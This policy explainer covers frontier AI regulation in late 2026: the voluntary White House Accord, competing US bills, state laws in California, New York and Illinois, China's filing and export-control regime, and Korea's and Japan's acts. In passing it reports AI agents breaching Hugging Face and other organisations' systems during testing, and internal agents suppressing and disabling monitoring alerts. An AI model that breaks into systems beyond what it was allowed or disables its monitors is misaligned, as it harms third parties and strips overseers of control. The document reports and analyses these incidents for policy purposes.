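On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of control: internal controls on the models, monitoring inside the company, independent audits and board oversight. The Accord is broader than the June order, which deals with cyber capabilities before release, because it also covers how companies manage their models day to day.

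The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, handles the Accord for the administration. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when members of the task force met the companies and agreed on some. The White House's list of companies at that meeting had SpaceX in place of xAI. CNA (2026) reported the dates:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce a process for introducing internal controls, including controls to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.
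- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review compliance.

An auditor hired at the end of December would start work a month before the company had to have minimum standards in place, so the first audits may have little to measure the company against. The companies also choose their own auditors, and according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), they face no penalty for missing a deadline.

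The deadlines still make the Accord easier to check than it was in September. By January, outsiders will be able to ask each company whether it has an auditor and whether its board committee has met, though they may not learn what the auditor found. Advocates of regulation want audits to be compulsory. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they act as they do.

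Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, but the Accord allows for later legislation. The White House has considered giving the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

### The bills in Congress

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

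Several bills now compete with it. The table compares the Kill Switch Act with three broader proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests models | How the government could stop one |
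|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block release or issue an emergency halt |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | The government could block a dangerous model |
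| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Deals with shutdown, not testing | The Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown |

The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding of the four. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, and the models would have to meet federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues also report that CAISI could limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities and could require human oversight of AI systems that do AI research. Such a requirement would in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

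*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that violations would carry civil penalties and that the emergency power would apply when a model poses "a serious and immediate danger". That power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's duties would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, those duties would begin around the end of 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem.

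Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The important difference is that the requirement would rest on a statute.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three broader bills and would set no binding federal safety standards. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original bill in July, with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. It put heavier duties on larger developers, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's revision expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).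 The revision also leaves stricter state laws in place, as do the SAFE and MONITOR bills. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

The Kill Switch Act is narrower. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned the company offering them at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security would have to issue the rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

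The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The SAFE AI Act would cover an unreleased model more easily because it requires testing before internal use.

In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a draft, separate from these four proposals, that would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid harm) and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

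Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would make it much harder to block a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), registered outside evaluators would regularly review each large developer and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Under such a law, the department could not have suspended Fable 5 on its own. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but a hearing before a judge would also answer much of the criticism of how the government handled the case.

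At the other extreme, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would halt development of systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the act would permanently ban AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

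### The new Congress

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and will control both chambers from January 2027. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before then.

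The Democrats' new majorities are too small to enact laws without Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. That is 290 votes in a full House, about 31 more than the Democrats will have, and 67 in a full Senate, 11 more than they will have. AP reports that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry, although some sceptical Republicans might support new rules.

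Democrats also have to decide who will write the bills. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, said in October that he had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority, according to Lau and colleagues.

Independent audits look like the easiest measure to agree on. Trump and six major companies have accepted them in the Accord, and Republicans and Democrats both backed them in the original FRONTIER Act. A power to block releases will be harder to pass into law, because the administration already exercises that power without statutory limits and has little reason to accept them.

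## What do US state laws require of frontier developers?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring the largest frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027.

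California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that it closely follows SB 53. Illinois's bill uses most of the same wording but adds compulsory audits. It passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

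### Companies and risks covered

The three laws use the same thresholds. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to the California State Assembly, the revenue threshold in SB 53 was $100 million before lawmakers raised it to meet objections.

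Most duties fall on large developers. Smaller developers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents, but none of the three laws sets a civil penalty for those that don't.

The laws deal only with "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

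- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

### The safety framework

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model has them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any materially changed version, with its reasons, within 30 days of making the change.

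With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It can remove trade secrets and security details but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of models.

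The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same list but asks developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. It also lets the state office in charge make rules and consider further reporting requirements. To operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois, a large developer must file a statement naming its main owners and contacts and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The model does not need state approval. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day.

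The table compares SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
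| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it occurred |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

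Only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties. These penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, whereas an EU fine can reach 3%. A company that commits many violations would pay more, but it could still treat the fines as a business cost.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. Theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model counts if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable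 authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

This definition is narrow. SB 53 does not clearly require developers to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody is hurt, although the European Commission counts weight theft as a serious incident. SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition that includes thefts causing property damage.

Whistleblower provisions in California and Illinois protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and the company cannot retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In California, if an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing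 evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

These sections do not cover engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with safety, even if they are the first to notice a problem. General whistleblower law may still help them. New York's Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend entirely on general law.

### Independent audits

From 2028, every large developer covered by the Illinois Act must hire an independent auditor each year. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on site.

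The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a significant step beyond laws that rely on developers' own documents. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the delayed start gives companies time to fit the audits into any programmes they already have for California and New York.

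A large developer that skips the Illinois audit can be fined, unlike a company that breaks its promise under the White House Accord to hire an auditor. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act and with its own framework, but the Act does not require an assessment of whether that framework is strict enough.

Two California measures from September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the people who do such checks. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan to have the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and to give developers of certified models some protection from injury lawsuits. AB 1405 began as a plan to create a state register of AI auditors and let the public report auditors' misconduct. SB 53 does not require developers to hire an auditor, but the Illinois audits will create demand for qualified ones.

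### Whether a weak framework is enough

These laws make a company publish a safety standard that it writes itself, rather than setting how safe its models must be. Breaking that standard is an offence that the attorney general can take to court. For example, if a developer's framework promises that outside experts will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before release, skipping the test breaks the law. Releasing a model without the test may be legal for a developer whose framework never promised it.

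Critics say this makes the law easy to satisfy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 sets a very low floor: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. In February 2026, his group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, when it released the GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance", according to Nolan (2026). The group argued that if OpenAI's rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release.

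The text of SB 53 largely supports Johnston. It sets no minimum level of safety, and it lets a company weaken its framework as long as it explains the change. Because the company has 30 days to publish the change, the public might learn of a weaker rule only after the company has released a model under it. The law also gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, since specific ones are easier to break.

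Disclosure rules still constrain companies somewhat. A company must cover all ten subjects, so it cannot leave out internal use or the security of its weights. It also cannot mislead the public about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Journalists and rival companies can compare frameworks and ask why one is weaker than another. New York's demand for detail may make vague promises harder to defend. But none of the three laws lets the state reject a framework for being too weak.

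### Enforcement in California

California had announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. Its main case against a frontier developer relies on older laws. In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and at the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

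Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. He alleges that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also accuses it of stonewalling state investigations. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the legal grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and does not mention SB 53. Bonta called the Hugging Face breach "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

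The older laws offer stronger remedies than SB 53, which provides only for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The breach also doesn't fit SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident well. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. The state would probably have to show that the models deceived OpenAI and materially increased catastrophic risk. A later disclosure fits the definition better. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

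Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported any of this to the state under SB 53, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law. Developers submit the reports through a web page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which gives no totals. Cal OES must publish its first annual report by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That report will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, so it may show how many incidents Cal OES reviewed but not which companies had them.

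### The dispute over preemption

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the US attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and to make states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

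The order cannot repeal or suspend a state law. To block one, the task force has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a valid federal law, and no federal statute on frontier models exists that SB 53 could conflict with. The task force could argue that a state is regulating interstate commerce, but that argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork even though they mostly affected farmers in other states.

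A free-speech argument may have a better chance. The order mentions laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech. SB 53's disclosures concern weapons and cyberattacks, which are less a matter of opinion, but the law also makes companies describe their own policies.

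Congress has much more power than the president to limit state AI laws. It can make federal law a ceiling, which stops states from adding stricter rules, or a floor, which lets them go further. A June 2026 House draft proposed preempting state law for three years. If Congress had passed it in 2026 and it had covered the Illinois Act, it would have delayed the first compulsory audits until at least 2029. The later SAFE, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER bills would set a floor.

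AI companies argue that fifty sets of state rules would be costly and confusing for a product they sell nationwide. They would have to track different definitions, deadlines and regulators, and might spend money on lawyers instead of safety. A large state could also set policy for the whole country, although people elsewhere cannot vote in its elections.

The states reply that Congress has not acted. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states without a comprehensive federal framework in place, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Bonta has warned against giving Congress exclusive authority over AI because it is gridlocked on both AI and data protection, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). A state can also try out a rule, such as the Illinois audit, before Congress decides whether to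 apply it nationally.

The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is so far weak for frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are similar enough to form a de facto national standard. A developer could write one framework for all three states, report every incident within 72 hours and use the Illinois audit as evidence elsewhere. The complaint would be stronger if other states chose different thresholds, as the Michigan bill would, or if New York's new office added many requirements of its own.

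The state laws also allow federal rules to replace some or all of their requirements. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal regime in place of its whole Act, but only if that regime also required independent audits at least as strict as the Act's.

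California has a financial reason to be lenient. It attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta's lawsuit suggests that the state is still willing to confront its largest AI companies, although the softening of SB 53 before it passed shows that industry objections also influence its laws.

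## How does China regulate general-purpose models?

China regulates AI through separate rules for particular kinds of service rather than a single AI statute. Most of these rules apply only when a company offers the service to the public. A developer that wants to launch a chatbot in mainland China must normally assess its safety and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

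China regulates AI through separate sets of rules, an approach that many observers call "vertical", in contrast to the EU's "horizontal" AI Act (Yu, 2026, *China's Approach to AI*). Rules on recommendation algorithms came first, in 2022, followed by rules on deepfakes and generative AI in 2023, labelling in 2025 and human-like services in 2026. One product can fall under several of these. For example, a companion chatbot that also makes pictures has to follow the rules on generative AI, labelling and human-like services.

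### The Interim Measures of 2023

Seven government agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI in July 2023, and the rules took effect that August. According to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through an API, which lets other software use the model. Companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt, so the Measures do not cover even a very powerful model if its developer uses it only internally.

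Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prevent content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, promotes terrorism or harms the nation's image. They must also prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and use training data from lawful sources. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report it to the authorities.

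Article 17 also requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning roughly those that could influence what many people think or do. The April 2023 draft would have required an assessment of every public generative AI service, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final wording is still broad enough to cover a general-purpose chatbot, because it can discuss politics with millions of people.

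### The tests before filing

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the details of the assessment. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of socialist values, such as inciting separatism or spreading pornography, and nine are kinds of discrimination. Another twelve concern business conduct and the rights of others, such as copyright and privacy. The remaining two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medical advice.

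A developer first checks its training data. Before collecting any data, it samples each source and must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After collection, it samples the data again and then filters all of it. In the final check, an assessor draws at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable.

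The developer also writes three sets of test questions for the model and updates them at least once a month.

| Test | Minimum number of questions in the set | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the model's answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
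| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

With the smallest permitted samples, a model can pass even if 100 of its 1,000 answers contain one of the listed risks and it answers 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. The limit on refusals stops a developer from passing with a model that won't discuss anything sensitive. The questions that a general-purpose model should answer must cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects.

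Some requirements concern the security of the model. The developer must check the model for backdoors, monitor user inputs for signs of an attack, and separate the computers it uses for training from those that run the service. It must also have a procedure for reassessing the model after an important update.

The "GB/T" label means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, but it serves as a basis for filing. Its drafters included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so some of the largest developers helped write the test for their own models. CSET says it is unclear whether the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

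### Filing and enforcement

A developer submits its assessment report when it files, according to AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, the earlier document behind the standard. The developer applies through the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration, and the national office completes the filing. A company that builds a product on a model someone else has filed only needs to register the product locally. For example, a Chinese bank that built a public assistant on a filed model would register the assistant and display the model's name and filing number.

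By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications built on filed models had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The number of filed services was 988 at the end of June, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), so the regulator completed about two filings a day from July to October. The filed services include products of very different sizes, because the Measures set no compute threshold and have no separate tier for frontier models.

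After launch, regulators can inspect a service and make the provider explain its training data and algorithms. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a breach or if the breach is serious. They can also take technical measures, such as blocking, against foreign services that break Chinese rules.

Many of the penalties come from other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. An amendment in force since 1 January 2026 raised that law's maximum fine for the most serious breaches to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) and added its first article on AI. Under that article, the state supports AI research and strengthens ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article does not specifically require developers to test their models.

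### Labels and human-like services

Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated text, audio, images and video under what University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* (2026) calls a "dual-labeling regime". One label is visible or audible to the user, such as a line of text on a picture. The other is in the file's metadata, where software can find it. These rules help people recognise deepfakes but do not limit what a model can do.

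Newer rules cover AI companions and similar services. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm, reports that five agencies published the rules on 10 April 2026 and that they took effect on 15 July. They apply to systems that simulate human personality, thinking and communication in continuous emotional interaction with users, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). These services must not generate content for minors that encourages unsafe behaviour or provokes extreme emotions.

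Article 8 also prohibits content that encourages or glorifies suicide or self-harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Providers must promptly identify and respond to dangers to users, and Digital Policy Alert notes that they must offer a convenient way to leave the service. Companion services go through the ordinary filing system, and the 133 services that completed filing in September and October included one companion service.

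Ethics rules from March 2026 cover more of the development process. Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review the work. Outside experts must also review some projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.

### Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control

The 31 risks in the national standard do not explicitly include cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Instructions for spreading a pathogen, for example, might still count as promoting terrorism or endangering national security, which are on the list. But the question sets test what a model writes and do not measure whether it can break into a network or help a scientist solve a problem in the laboratory.

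The pass mark also suits ordinary content better than catastrophic risk. A regulator may tolerate a chatbot that gives an offensive answer to one in ten provocative questions, but a model that gave real help with a biological weapon in one of ten attempts would be dangerous, because an attacker could keep asking.

Chinese guidance deals with these dangers more directly. In September 2025, the national committee for cybersecurity standards and the country's computer emergency centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The framework covers cyberattacks, the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the loss of human control. It recommends safeguards but imposes no legal duties. The committee is also responsible for the national standard on generative AI, so it could later turn some of these recommendations into tests.

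In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a more detailed framework for frontier developers. It resembles the safety frameworks that the EU's code of practice requires, but sets two kinds of limit. Crossing a "yellow line" is an early warning, and the developer should then strengthen safeguards and restrict use more tightly. Crossing a "red line" means the risk is unacceptable and the developer should stop deployment or further development. No authority can punish a developer for ignoring the framework.

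### The proposed export controls

Binding rules for the most capable models may instead come from trade law. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list. The proposal would ban exports of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The bans would cover AI tools for attacking sensitive computer systems and for generating malicious code. The proposal was still a draft when the firm published its analysis on 17 November.

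ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains which large models would need a licence. A developer would need one to export a model's weights, source code or other core technology if the model meets any of these conditions:

- its training used at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

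According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the compute threshold. The largest used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold but well below this one. Four had more than 2 trillion parameters.

Many Chinese models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so a model can pass the parameter threshold with relatively little compute. Judging by its name, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, one of the four, has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion for each token. With P = 95 billion in the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, it would need about 175 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10^26 FLOP.

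The commerce ministry gave safety as one reason for the planned export curbs. It wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a spokesperson quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). In its answers to reporters, reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry discussed cyberattacks in connection with AI but mentioned pathogens only in connection with biotechnology.

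The answers also describe large exceptions. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, and new open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences. A Chinese developer could let foreigners use a restricted model through an API, a website or an app without an export licence. Installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export, but the developer could get an automatic licence if it used its own cloud. These export rules would not limit what a developer offers inside China.

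One part of the plan took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies with the commerce ministry in advance. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) cites an account linked to state media, which reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them abroad. Registration gives the ministry information about planned exports but is not a licence.

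Developers have already become more cautious about cyber capabilities. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its latest Qwen model without publishing the weights. The draft may explain part of this caution, but Z.AI was already reviewing the security of GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights in August, two months before the ministries announced their plan.

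### Compulsory control or content control?

Some observers think China already has the compulsory pre-release check that other governments are still debating, a view expressed in the title of Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026). The filing system strongly supports this view, because a Chinese developer cannot lawfully offer a general-purpose chatbot to the public without an assessment and a filing. The American review is voluntary, and the EU does not require approval before release.

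A filing is formally different from a licence, but it can work like one. AI Safety HK's *Global AI Governance Frameworks* describes Baidu and SenseTime as "approved" to launch public services two weeks after the Measures took effect. This shows that the government can make large companies wait for clearance.

Others see the system mainly as a means of controlling information. AI Safety HK considers information control the only area where the rules impose real constraints. It reports legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang's argument that China's AI laws do more to encourage the industry than to restrict it. In her view, rules such as the Interim Measures signal to investors and officials that the government supports AI. The final Measures were much softer than the draft, and regulators have since relaxed the security assessment.

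The text of the rules supports this interpretation. A service must file if it might influence public opinion, regardless of whether it can write malware, and the published tests concentrate on content. The exemption for internal use also excludes much of the frontier risk. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. A similar incident at a Chinese developer might break hacking laws, but the Interim Measures would not have required the developer to assess the model first. The Measures also do not mention publishing weights, so it is unclear whether they cover a developer that only offers a model for download.

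The evidence on catastrophic risk favours the critics. China can stop a chatbot from reaching the public, but the published tests would not stop one for being too good at hacking or biology. Regulators may run further tests in private, but a developer could not prepare for those by following the standard.

The government could close much of this gap without a new statute. Ding and Anderson report that in early November, China's top economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers and intended to build security into the development process. If those standards include tests for dangerous capabilities, the Cyberspace Administration could require developers to pass the tests before filing. Models that never reach the public would still be exempt unless the government also changed the scope of the Interim Measures.

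## How do the South Korean and Japanese AI laws differ?

Unlike China, South Korea and Japan each have a general AI law. South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes duties on companies and allows small fines. Japan's AI Promotion Act mostly organises the government's own work, and companies that ignore it face no penalty. South Korea's parliament passed its law in December 2024, according to CoinGeek's *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures* (2026), and Japan's parliament passed its law in May 2025.

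In practice, the two countries differed less in 2026. The South Korean government has put off fines until at least January 2027, and the Japanese government is preparing a bill that would add penalties to its law.

### Duties under the Korean Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, together with an enforcement decree that sets details such as thresholds. The act covers high-impact AI, generative AI and high-performance AI, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that if a system is both high-impact and high-performance, its operator has both sets of duties.

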